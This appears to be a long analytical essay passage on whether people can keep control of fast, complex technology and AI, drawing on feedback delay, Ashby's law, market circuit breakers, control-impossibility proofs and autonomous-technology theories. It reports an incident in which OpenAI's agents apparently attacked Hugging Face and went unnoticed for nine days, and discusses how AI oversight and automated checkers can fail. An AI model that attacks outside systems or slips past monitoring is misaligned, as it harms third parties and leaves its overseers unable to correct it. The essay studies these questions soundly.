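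To find the strongest correction that is safe, we can look for a swing that neither grows nor dies away. Substituting x = cos(ωt) into the equation gives k·cos(ωT) = g and k·sin(ωT) = ω. Dividing one by the other gives

tan(ωT)/(ωT) = 1/(gT)

The left side is greater than 1 for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, so the equation has a solution only if gT is less than 1. When gT is 0.5, the correction works if k is between g and about 2.5g. When gT is 0.9, k must be between g and about 1.17g. When gT is 1 or more, no strength of correction works.

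For something that doubles at regular intervals, g is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. Suppose a problem doubles every four months, which is between the doubling times of 89 and 196 days that METR measured for the time horizon of AI models. The delay must then be less than six months. If a government needs two years to respond, gT is about 4.2, more than four times the limit. The problem would double six times, growing to 64 times its original size, before the first correction took effect.

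By this test Heylighen's virus is out of control even on the original network, since a daily doubling and a ten-day delay give a gT of 6.9. But he could still be right that people have enough time, because the equation describes a controller who keeps counteracting growth without removing its cause. An antivirus program that protects every computer stops the growth however late it arrives, although it can't undo the damage already done. The same is true of a ban on a harmful chemical.

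The equation also assumes that growth is constant, that the controller's strength is unlimited, and that x measures the harm people want to correct. But METR measures what AI can do, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily cause twice as much harm. Existing safeguards may be good enough for the new model, or its maker may delay its release. The figure of 4.2 is a good argument against relying on a regulator who waits for harm and then responds in proportion, but it doesn't measure how much control people have lost.

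A controller can also get around the limit by predicting x. Someone who knows the growth rate, and remembers which corrections haven't taken effect yet, can calculate what x will be when the next correction takes effect and respond to that value instead. With a perfect forecast, this works for any delay.

Real forecasts contain errors, and the errors grow along with the problem. With a four-month doubling and a two-year delay, a disturbance the forecaster misses at the start will be 64 times as large when the correction arrives. Getting the growth rate wrong can be worse. A quantity that doubles every 196 days grows about 13-fold in two years, but one that doubles every 89 days grows nearly 300-fold. Forecasting is therefore most useful when growth is regular and the delay is only a few doublings long.

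### Market crashes and circuit breakers

Stock markets provide some of the best evidence about correction at machine speed, because exchanges record the time of every trade. On Monday 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. Heylighen, who calls the crash "Black Wednesday", blames computer programs that sold shares when prices fell below a set level. Their sales lowered prices further, which set off more sales.

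Investors had sold in panics before, but Heylighen argues that the lack of delay was new. Traders used to need time to learn a price and place an order, and meanwhile they could ask whether the shares were really worth less. Those who decided they weren't could buy them cheaply, which helped to stop the fall. Economists still disagree about how much the trading programs contributed to the crash, partly because prices also fell sharply in countries with little computerised trading.

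The crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and recovered most of the loss the same day. According to a report that September by the American securities and futures regulators, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in an important stock index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The pause seems to have helped by interrupting a chain of rapid selling, since five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to work out what is happening.

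The physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors looked for even faster events in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology beyond Human Response Time* (2013). They counted a crash or spike when a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these between 2006 and 2011. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that she is in trouble.

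Nobody could have stopped most of these events by hand. But the markets kept working through thousands of them, so a market can stay usable without people correcting every fast fluctuation. The study shows that human traders couldn't keep up with machines at this time scale, but not that regulators had lost control over days or months.

Regulators responded to the big crashes by adding ways to slow or stop trading. Heylighen reports that investigators of the 1987 crash recommended building delays into the trading programs, and he mentions that the economist James Tobin proposed a tax on currency trades for a similar reason. American exchanges now have circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically after a large fall. If the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, trading normally stops for fifteen minutes, as happened four times in March 2020. People choose the threshold in advance, when they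 have time to think, and a computer applies it immediately.

A badly designed circuit breaker can make things worse. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after investors rushed to sell before it halted trading. Circuit breakers also work only if their designers know in advance what to measure. An exchange can watch prices, but the owner of Wiener's bottle factory would first have to realise that unsold bottles needed to be counted.

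Some researchers want to impose similar delays on AI. In a simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), mandatory waits for authorisation slow down the most intelligent agents the most, because those agents waste the least time searching. If a task requires 20 days of waiting, an agent that needs 100 days of work takes 20% longer, but an agent that needs one day of work takes 21 times as long. This works only if the agents can't get around the authorisation. An exchange can enforce a halt because trades go through its own computers, but nobody has that power over the whole internet.

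### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, and reporting by Fortune give these dates:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

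OpenAI therefore moved to contain its agents nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Like the owner of the bottle factory, the company could have stopped its machines but didn't know it needed to. Nine days is close to the ten that Heylighen thought reasonable for organising a response to a virus.

We can't tell from the dates how much of the delay was unavoidable. People may need days to investigate an attack, but an automatic alarm can go off in seconds if someone has set it to look for the right thing. OpenAI also didn't lose control permanently, since it later paused some of its training while it improved its safeguards. The incident is good evidence that a leading AI company can learn too late what its systems have done, but not that faster detection is impossible.

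### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute goes further in "Control Inversion" (2025), arguing that superintelligent AI would think so much faster and more deeply than people that control would be "either impossible or meaningless". Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes Aguirre's analogy of a human chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sleeps, several working weeks go by. Her employees mean well, but they can't wait for her, so they develop ways to make decisions without her. Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

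At that speed, if she takes a week to respond to something, nearly a year passes at the company. By the delay condition, she could not contain a problem that doubles in less than about eight months of company time if she corrects in proportion to what she last saw. She would have plenty to look at but little time to think about it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) likewise concludes that any agent's decisions become "more informed but less reasoned" when its environment speeds up.

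The analogy is better than the story of the rebellious slave because the employees want only to get on with their work and don't want to harm anyone. The chief executive loses control because waiting for her is expensive. So Samuel's reply that machines have no will of their own doesn't rebut the analogy.

But a difference in speed is not enough to make her lose control. A board of directors that meets only four days a year can still dismiss the management and refuse to approve a merger, because important decisions are held until it meets and auditors work on its behalf between meetings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly proposes that people stop approving each action an AI takes but keep authority over its objectives, its limits and the procedures for stepping in. The slow chief executive could likewise set a spending limit and require her signature for anything the company can't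 undo.

She would face two difficulties that a board doesn't. Her auditors would have to work at the company's speed, so in the case of AI they would probably be machines too, and she would have to trust them. She would also have to foresee, a year of company time ahead, which decisions would be important.

Competition would put pressure on her even if she solved both problems. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Aguirre's earlier essay Keep the Future Human, a chief executive faces rivals whose AI makes faster and better decisions. She follows her own system's advice because it is good "over and over again", until her job is little more than clicking on "yes, go ahead". If her company waits for her, it may lose to one that doesn't wait for its chief executive, but it wouldn't fall behind if every company had to wait. The analogy therefore makes a good case that slow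 people can't supervise fast machines one decision at a time. Aguirre concludes that people can't control the machines at all, but that follows only if people will also be unable to make the most important decisions wait.

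## Whether human controllers can handle the complexity

A controller with plenty of time can still fail because it has too few responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, formalized this idea in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinct states a system can be in, or the number of distinct responses a controller can make.

### Ashby's law

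Ashby treated control as a game. A disturbance occurs, the controller sees it and chooses a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. He assumed that if the controller always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of disturbance and the controller has 10 responses. By Ashby's assumption, each response produces any given outcome for at most one disturbance. The 10 responses can therefore bring at most 10 disturbances to the same outcome, so the 1,000 disturbances lead to at least 100 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller, however clever it is, achieves it for at most 10 disturbances and fails for at least 990.

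Cyberneticians usually write the law in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, measured in bits. A set of n possibilities has a variety of log₂ n bits, so doubling the number of possibilities adds one bit. The 1,000 disturbances have 9.966 bits and the 10 responses have 3.322, so the outcomes have at least 6.644 bits, which is the same minimum of 100 outcomes.

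One of Ashby's exercises shows how much depends on his assumption. A butler knows that one of three people is coming to dinner. The first drinks only sherry or wine, the second only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. Gin and sherry are enough, because sherry suits both the first and the third.

Some disturbances need no response. A tortoise's shell reduces many different blows and bites to the same harmless result. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on Principia Cybernetica Web, accounts for this passive protection by subtracting a further term, K, from the right-hand side. If the protection makes the 1,000 disturbances equivalent in groups of 20, K is 4.322 bits, and the minimum falls from 100 outcomes to 5.

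A controller also has to know which response to give. Ashby connected his law to a result by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had proved that the amount of noise a correction channel can remove from a message is limited by the amount of information the channel can carry. Ashby argued that the variety a controller can remove is similarly limited by the amount of information that passes through it.

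In another of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million he would need to follow everything. Even if he knew everything the divisions did, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day. Chin and colleagues similarly count a controller's reaction time, reach and physical power as part of its variety.

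Real generals still win battles, because most of those ten million bits don't matter to them. Dewhurst (1991) makes roughly this complaint in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calling the law "a limited tautology" and warning that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways of designing a controller. Ashby accepted that no experiment could refute the law, since it concerns only how one can arrange the entries in a table, but whether a real problem fits the table is a question of fact. An economist may distinguish thousands of states of an economy or only boom and slump, so one must decide which differences matter before saying how much variety a society has.

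### Whether a controller needs a model

A controller that has to match its responses to what is happening seems to need some model of the system it controls. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof of this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best possible regulators (their word for controllers) always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

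Conant and Ashby considered control better when outcomes had lower entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become less predictable. If a controller sometimes responds differently to the same situation, and those responses lead to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by choosing the response with the more common outcome more often. It therefore isn't the best possible controller. The best controller may still switch between responses that lead to the same outcome, but it doesn't need to. The simplest of the best controllers gives a single response to each situation, and Conant and Ashby called this mapping a model.

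People usually expect a model to do more than map situations to responses. A thermostat that turns a boiler on below 18°C and off above 22°C has such a mapping, but it can't predict tomorrow's temperature. If the same response is best in every situation, the mapping contains no information about the system. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since an airport where every flight crashed would have perfectly predictable outcomes.

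Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't support the word "every" in the title of their paper. Conant and Ashby conceded that a controller could be equally successful without being a model, although they considered such a controller unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in the real world. One is that each situation has a fixed probability, whatever the controller does. But a government that raises taxes, for example, changes which situations it will face next year.

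Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem with weaker assumptions. They start with a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. An agent is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay in good states forever. They show that an outside observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses new things. But the beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple artificial creatures that do their jobs with no apparent model. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, since another observer might attribute different ones to the same agent.

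If two situations need different responses, a controller that can't tell them apart will get at least one of them wrong. These results require a government to distinguish such situations, but not to maintain a replica of its society.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives an example from the oversight of AI agents. A company permits one agent to read confidential documents about a deal and another to send messages to the trading desk. A log records both actions, but not whether information from the documents reached the trading desk, so an auditor can't distinguish an ordinary day from a breach. Keeping more logs of the same kind wouldn't help.

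Janssen applies Ashby's law to audits as well. An auditor who visits once acts once, while the agents keep finding new ways to carry out their tasks. He presents this as an application of the law, not a proof, and notes that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't cover an auditor who only looks back and can't affect what happens next. He has also designed an experiment to test whether experts reach better findings with richer records, but hasn't reported any results.

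### Hierarchies and societies

Ashby applied his law to politics and concluded that Hitler had only as much control over Germany as one man can have, although people commonly said his control was total.

Bar-Yam makes a similar argument about organisations in *Human Civilization II*, a chapter of a textbook on complex systems. If one person controls a hierarchy, the behaviour of the organisation as a whole must be less complex than the behaviour of that person. This limit doesn't apply to the details of what each member does. Describing every step of 10,000 marching soldiers would take a huge amount of information, but the army still goes only where the general sends it.

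Bar-Yam sees evidence that organisations are moving away from hierarchical control, and takes this as a sign that human civilisation has become more complex than any individual. On this view, people can no longer fully understand the social and economic processes around them, though being part of the larger system protects them from many dangers. The evidence is suggestive at best. Firms may have removed layers of management simply because communication became cheaper, and Bar-Yam acknowledges that there is only one human civilisation to study.

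The argument applies to what one person can direct, not to what people can control together. A hospital with 500 doctors treats many more conditions than its director could, because the doctors choose the treatments themselves. Bar-Yam concludes that if no individual can understand the whole system, none can be trusted to decide whose rights to sacrifice for its benefit.

Other writers expect the problem to get worse. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe a positive feedback loop in which people with better models of the world change it more, which makes it harder to model. Farming, for example, gave people a reliable food supply but also larger settlements with new problems of storage, waste and trade. Veitas and Weinbaum think models now lag behind change, so people act on unreliable models and destabilise the world further.

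They propose to replace fixed hierarchies such as nation states with temporary coalitions, organised like open-source software projects or academic collaborations. Such a network could produce many more responses than one government. But cooperation would be optional, and some problems need everyone to cooperate. The ban on CFCs would have achieved much less if each manufacturer had been free to ignore it.

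*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies the study of complex systems to AI. Developers can predict how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which practical abilities it will acquire. Failures can also spread between networks, as when a power cut takes down internet services that the power grid needs. Kolt and colleagues therefore criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, since a regulator who prepares only for foreseeable problems has no response ready for others.

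They recommend acting early and on a large scale, and revising rules as new information arrives. They also prefer some open-ended standards to detailed rules that try to cover every case. A standard such as "take reasonable care" lets someone who can see the situation choose the response, so it gives a regulator a greater variety of responses than a list written in advance. However, companies have more trouble working out what such a standard requires of them.

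Kolt and colleagues also warn that many products depend on a few large AI models, so a small defect in one model can appear in every product built on it. In Ashby's terms, this dependence has an advantage, because one repair may fix a defect shared by a thousand products, whereas a thousand different defects would each need their own.

### Arguments that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that no amount of effort will let humanity completely "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that people can control advanced AI even in principle.

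One of his objections to simple obedience is that some orders are paradoxical. A machine told to "disobey" can't do as it is told. Literal obedience can also be dangerous, for example if a self-driving car stops in the middle of a motorway because a passenger said "stop". A car that works out what the passenger needs may be safer, but it also makes more of the decisions.

Yampolskiy concentrates on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He reasons that anyone who solved this case could handle the easier ones. That is right, but failing to control the hardest system doesn't show that people will fail with easier ones. He leaves those for future work and grants that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. He adds that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. This is a prediction about what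 people will choose to build, which no theorem about computers can establish.

He also holds that partial safety is not enough, because one mistake by a superintelligence could be fatal to humanity. This is his best reason for asking for a guarantee, but it applies only to systems that could do that much damage. People accept aircraft and medicines without proof that they are perfectly safe.

Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors offered a more formal argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They started from Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. They then imagined a checker that can determine whether any given program will harm people. Suppose a program runs a harmless calculation and then, if the calculation ever stops, harms people. To determine whether this program will harm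 people, the checker must determine whether the calculation stops. A checker that worked for every program would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and his co-authors concluded that nobody can guarantee to contain a superintelligence, because it could run any program.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program, while people need the right answer only about the programs they run. No theorem rules out proving that a particular program is safe, as Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe example shows.

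A cautious checker can also avoid the problem by reporting "safe" only when it finds a proof, and "unknown" otherwise. If people run only the programs it reports as safe, they will never run a harmful one, provided that its definition of harm is right. They will lose the use of many harmless programs, but this may be acceptable. Designers can limit a program in advance as well. Nobody can say in general whether a program will ever stop, but a timer that cuts the power after an hour guarantees that it will stop by then.

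Some critics go further and say the proof is irrelevant because real computers have finite memory, so in principle one can always find out whether a program stops. That is little help to a human controller in practice, because even a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far more than anyone could check.

Today's AI models are hard to verify because nobody has written down an exact definition of harm for a computer to check, and because the models are far too large to check completely, the way someone could check tic-tac-toe. Turing's proof has little to do with this difficulty. Even a strict limit may not be enough. If engineers proved that a system could only answer "yes" or "no", a person could still follow a bad answer and cause a disaster. The impossibility proofs don't show that people will lose control of a deliberately limited system, but somebody still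 has to find limits that work.

### How a limited controller can cope

Ashby did not think his law made large systems uncontrollable. He argued that the difficulty came mainly from the variety of the disturbances, which a controller can often reduce, rather than from the size of the system.

One way for a controller to cope with more disturbances than it has responses is to protect only what is essential. Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the few quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as its temperature or blood volume. Suppose a controller has 10 responses to 1,000 possible disturbances, but 900 of the disturbances don't threaten any essential variable. Its responses can reduce the other 100 disturbances to no fewer than 10 different outcomes. If 10 different outcomes are acceptable, the 10 responses may be enough.

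A society can likewise concentrate on securing food and water and preventing war, and let most other things vary. But someone has to choose the right variables. Refrigerator makers, for example, overlooked the ozone layer for decades. Ashby also mentioned lowering one's standards, which always makes control achievable but may make it worth little.

A controller can also restrict the system in advance. If all drivers keep to the same side of the road, each faces far fewer situations than if everyone chose freely. If a bank lets an AI agent read accounts but not move money, it needs no response to mistaken transfers by that agent. The bank loses some of the benefit, because the agent can't make useful transfers either. Kolt and colleagues judge that AI systems in closed environments, or with few connections to other systems, probably pose less severe risks.

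Sometimes the restriction already exists and the controller only has to discover it. Patients arrive with thousands of combinations of symptoms, but a doctor may find that most of these combinations come from a few dozen diseases. Ashby thought that if a controller can't increase its own capacity, finding such regularities may be its only hope.

Dividing the work can help enormously. Suppose the 1,000 disturbances are combinations of three separate faults, in the electricity, the water and the telephones, and that each fault takes one of 10 forms. One person with 10 responses would be overwhelmed. But three specialists with 10 responses each can produce 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, one for each disturbance, without any of them needing to understand the whole.

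This works only if the problems are separate. If the electrician's repair shuts off the water pumps, the specialists have to coordinate, which takes time away from repairs. In the cascading failures that Kolt and colleagues describe, the problems are no longer separate. A society that wants to divide the work may therefore need to keep some of its networks apart, even if joining them would be more efficient.

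### Amplifying human control

People can also use machines to increase their own variety. In 1956 Ashby proposed an "intelligence amplifier". He reasoned that solving a problem means selecting a good answer from many possible ones, and that a machine could multiply a person's power to select, as an engine multiplies muscle power. The person would say what counts as a solution, and the machine would search until it found one. For example, an economist might set targets for unemployment, crime and family income, and leave the machine to find a policy that met them all.

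Someone who can examine 100 plans a year would need 10,000 years to get through a million, while a machine that examines 1,000 plans a second would need less than 17 minutes. But the machine considers only the targets it has been given, which is the danger Wiener illustrated with the monkey's paw. If the economist forgets to mention clean air, the machine may choose a plan that meets every target but poisons the city's air. A longer search can make this more likely, because it turns up more plans that meet the targets in ways nobody intended.

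The British management theorist Stafford Beer developed Ashby's ideas into what he called variety engineering. Managers face far more variety than they can handle, so Beer advised them to filter what reaches them and amplify what they send out. A sales summary is a filter, and a company-wide rule is an amplifier because it applies one decision to thousands of cases.

Beer tried this on a national scale in Project Cybersyn, which he designed for the Chilean government from 1971. State-run factories sent daily figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, and its software looked for unusual changes. A factory had some time to fix a problem before the warning went to officials at the next level. This let officials ignore the thousands of figures that looked normal. The system was still incomplete when a military coup ended the project in September 1973, so it is stronger evidence that a government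 can build such filters than that the filters improve an economy.

### Who controls the amplifier

Ashby's theory contains a good argument that people can control a machine that has much more variety than they do. If a perfect regulator obeys whoever sets its target, that person has complete control over the outcome, because the regulator will deal with every disturbance. For example, the owner of a thermostat needs only enough variety to choose a temperature.

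The argument depends on the machine being both perfect and obedient. Otherwise people must control the machine as well, and the control engineer Edwin Chong, whom Yampolskiy quotes, describes the AI control problem as one of "controlling controllers". Ashby's law applies at this level too. Suppose a machine handles all 1,000 disturbances but can go wrong in 50 ways, each of which needs a different correction. A person with 10 responses now faces at least 5 outcomes, compared with 100 without the machine. But if the machine can go wrong in 5,000 ways, the minimum rises to 500, and the person would have been better off without it.

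A person can deal with all 5,000 faults by switching the machine off, but this brings back the original 1,000 disturbances, and the person still has only 10 responses to them. An off switch is therefore a good safeguard only for people who can manage without the machine for a while.

Another option is to use AI systems to check other AI systems. Kolt and colleagues think that oversight by people alone may fail at the scale of modern AI, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults will get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 10% will. Shared blind spots are a real danger, because Kolt and colleagues report that different models built in similar ways can have the same weakness.

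Adding more checkers doesn't remove the need for people to check something themselves. They don't have to match the variety of the whole system, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. An official who can't follow a machine's plan for distributing food can still visit a village and count the sacks that arrived. But by then the food has gone out, and she can't learn from the count whether the next village got any.

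## Whether technology directs its own development

Even if people have plenty of time and enough ways to respond, competition with rivals could leave them no choice about which technologies they use. This is the main argument for the autonomous technology thesis, which holds that technology follows its own logic.

### The argument from competition

Some techniques produce more than others from the same money, labour or materials. Firms, armies and states that adopt a more efficient technique gain an advantage over those that don't. Those that refuse it must eventually adopt it or lose customers, battles or independence. The more efficient technique therefore spreads whatever individuals prefer, and their choices don't alter the direction of change.

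Suppose firms with a tenth of an industry's output adopt a new machine and grow by 10% a year, while the others refuse it on principle and grow by 2%. After 50 years the adopters produce about 83% of the output, even though no owner has changed his mind.

No machine needs a will of its own for this to happen, so Samuel's reply to Wiener doesn't affect the argument. But the argument assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as efficient, and it infers what all firms could do together from what each can do alone.

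### Butler, Ellul, Mumford and Winner

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler compared machines to evolving species. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. His tobacco pipe, for example, had a small useless lump under the bowl, left over from a flat base that once kept the hot pipe from marking the table. In this account, people select machines one at a time, but nobody chooses the overall result. Butler thought the result would be the supremacy of machines, which he called "simply a question of time".

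He proposed, with some irony, to destroy every machine. If people found this impossible, he wrote, it would prove that their servitude had already begun. This conclusion is hasty, because a society that can't live without machines may still manage without a particular one, just as a person who can't give up food can still choose what to eat.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, used the word "technique" for any method that makes a human activity more efficient, which covers advertising and office management as well as machines. According to *Ellul and Technique*, an outline of his thought, the role of technique began to change in the eighteenth century, when people started looking for the "one best means" in everything they did.

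Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954), argues that modern technique has an "automatism of technical choice", meaning that once someone has measured two methods and found one more efficient, the engineer or official has nothing left to decide and merely records the result. He also describes "self-augmentation", in which thousands of people make small improvements without a common plan, and each technique causes problems that people solve with further techniques. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, quotes Ellul's conclusion that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy".

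The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* explains that Ellul thought technique as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could govern individual technologies. When Ellul presented this argument at a conference, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but complained that he made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Reason's *The Technological Society*, a hostile review of Ellul's book, likewise objects that he personifies technique and denies that people are the agents of technical progress. These complaints about his language are fair, but the argument from competition does not depend on that language.

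A more damaging criticism came from Gerard Piel, the editor of Scientific American, who suggested that Ellul's notion of technique was too broad. If technique includes every efficient method, it includes the laws and campaigns that people use to resist technology. For example, Turner (2025), in *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, wants people to rein in the world's technology but thinks this will require new systems for collecting and acting on vast amounts of data. Ellul could count those systems as a further expansion of technique. He could say the same of almost any attempt at control, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against his theory.

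In the foreword to the American edition, Ellul wrote that his forecast would fail if there were a general war, if God intervened, or if enough people recognised the threat and asserted their freedom.

Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, was more concerned with power. In 1964 he contrasted democratic technics, which centre on people and allow variety, with authoritarian technics, which centre on a system and demand uniformity. He called the modern combination of technology and bureaucracy the "megamachine". Hong reports that Mumford saw one great weakness in the older authoritarian systems, their dependence on people who could resist and disobey. Automation removed this weakness, and he thought the system could then escape the control of even its top managers.

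Mumford hoped that people would disobey anyway and cut the system back until it left room for human purposes. He admired the astronaut John Glenn, who insisted on flying his spacecraft by hand when the automatic controls began to fail. But Glenn could do this only because engineers had built in manual controls.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner quotes Mumford's view that mankind needs "something like a spontaneous religious conversion". Winner thought people misunderstood technology as well as valuing the wrong things. He wrote that they had accepted its disruptions as inevitable "simply because no one bothered to ask" about other possibilities.

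He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people change their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a hospital with a new records system might start to judge its doctors by whatever the system can count. People can lose control this way without any competition, and the loss is easier to reverse than one caused by competition. Winner proposed that people examine technologies as carefully as they examine laws, and temporarily disconnect selected systems to learn how much they depend on them.

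### Haff's technosphere

The American earth scientist Peter Haff (2014) argues in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* that large-scale technology has become a "quasi-autonomous" global system, which he calls the technosphere. Its parts include people as well as power grids, banks, governments, farms and office memos. He summarizes how it works in six rules. The railway examples are not his.

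| Rule | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | Large components can't directly influence the behaviour of their human parts | A rail network affects a passenger only through things like a train or a timetable |
| Impotence | Most people can't significantly influence large systems | One passenger who stays at home doesn't change the timetable |
| Control | A person can't control a system that has more behaviours than he has | One dispatcher can't deal with every possible fault |
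| Reciprocity | A person can interact directly only with systems of his own size | The passenger talks to a ticket inspector, not to the network |
| Performance | Most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running | Drivers run the trains and commuters pay for them |
| Provision | The technosphere must keep most people alive and able to function | A railway whose workers starved would stop |

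The rule of control is Ashby's law applied to one person. The rule of provision is the most reassuring of the six, but it seems to depend on the rule of performance. If machines did all the work that keeps the technosphere running, the system could continue without providing for people.

Most of the rules are plausible, but they don't show that nobody can steer technology. The rule of impotence covers "most humans" and the rule of control covers "a human", so neither applies to a parliament or an alliance of states. *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (Donges, Lucht and colleagues, 2017) finds that Haff nonetheless denies people any collective agency, even if they have some as individuals.

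### Land's runaway circuit

The British philosopher Nick Land, the best-known advocate of accelerationism, treats economic growth itself as the agent. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he describes a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry drive each other. In *Teleoplexy*, an essay excerpt published by Urbanomic, he adds that saving diverts resources from consumption into productive equipment, so capital and technology grow as a single process. He concludes that the circuit has no purpose but growth, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

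Land also argues that acceleration shortens the time available for decisions, so by the time people discuss the problem, it is too late to act. He calls this "brake failure".

However, in an earlier blog post, *Re-Accelerationism*, Land claims that a "decelerator" made up of progressive institutions gradually drains the momentum of industrial capitalism and tends to overshoot as it corrects. Unlike Ellul and Mumford, he wants to release this brake and let growth run away. But if his decelerator works, industrial capitalism is not running away, so he can't use both descriptions of the same economy to show that people have lost control.

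Some of his argument is also true by definition. He rules out an anti-capitalist acceleration because he counts anything that keeps feeding acceleration as capital. That definition doesn't show whether a government could direct investment towards one technology instead of another.

### Who decides what counts as better

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker question whether one technology can be better than another in general. Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s many athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring. Many women and older men considered it dangerous, and some designers responded by trying lower wheels and chain drives. Inventors later introduced the air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't consider vibration a problem, and they laughed at the tyre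 until people began winning races on it. They then wanted it for speed.

A bicycle couldn't win just by being more efficient, because the groups involved wanted different things from it. Pinch and Bijker argue that a design settles when the relevant groups come to regard their problems as solved. Competition still mattered, but people's preferences set the standard that firms had to meet. Once most buyers wanted low bicycles with air-filled tyres, a manufacturer who made only high-wheelers was in trouble, whatever his own preference.

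In a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, Winner objected that this approach explains how technologies arise but neglects how they affect people, and that it tends to leave out groups that had no say in the design.

The historian Thomas Hughes combined the two views. His *Networks of Power* (1983) compares the early electricity systems of Chicago, Berlin and London. Engineers in all three cities had access to much the same technology, but London ended up with dozens of small power companies, largely because local authorities wanted to keep control. As a system grows, however, it acquires what Hughes called technological momentum, because investors want a return on their money, engineers have specialised skills, and customers have bought equipment that depends on it.

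In a 1969 article, Thomas Hughes traced the momentum of one chemical process in Germany. During the First World War, BASF built large high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds. When the war ended, its engineers and equipment didn't have enough work, so the company looked for other uses for them, including making petrol from coal. That petrol was too expensive to compete, and in 1933 the successor firm, IG Farben, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. The process continued because people had an investment to protect. Efficiency can't explain it, since ordinary petrol was cheaper.

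Hughes insisted that a technological system with momentum is not autonomous. People can still change its direction, though slowly and with some difficulty.

### From one person to everyone

Even if every firm and every person is powerless alone, they may still have power together. Suppose two fishing fleets can each buy larger nets. If neither does, each earns 10 million a year. If only one does, it earns 12 million and the other earns 4 million. If both do, they overfish and each earns 6 million. Each fleet earns more with the larger nets whatever the other does, so each has a reason to buy them. Yet both would earn more under an enforceable ban. The fact that neither fleet can hold out alone is therefore a reason to have a ban, and it doesn't show that a ban would fail.

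A rule can also change which technique competition favours. In the earlier example, if a government taxed the new machine so heavily that the firms using it grew by 1% a year instead of 10%, their share of output would fall from 10% to about 6% over 50 years. Firms would still compete, but the government would have changed what they need to do to succeed. Dog breeders have long directed selection in a similar way to get the animals they want.

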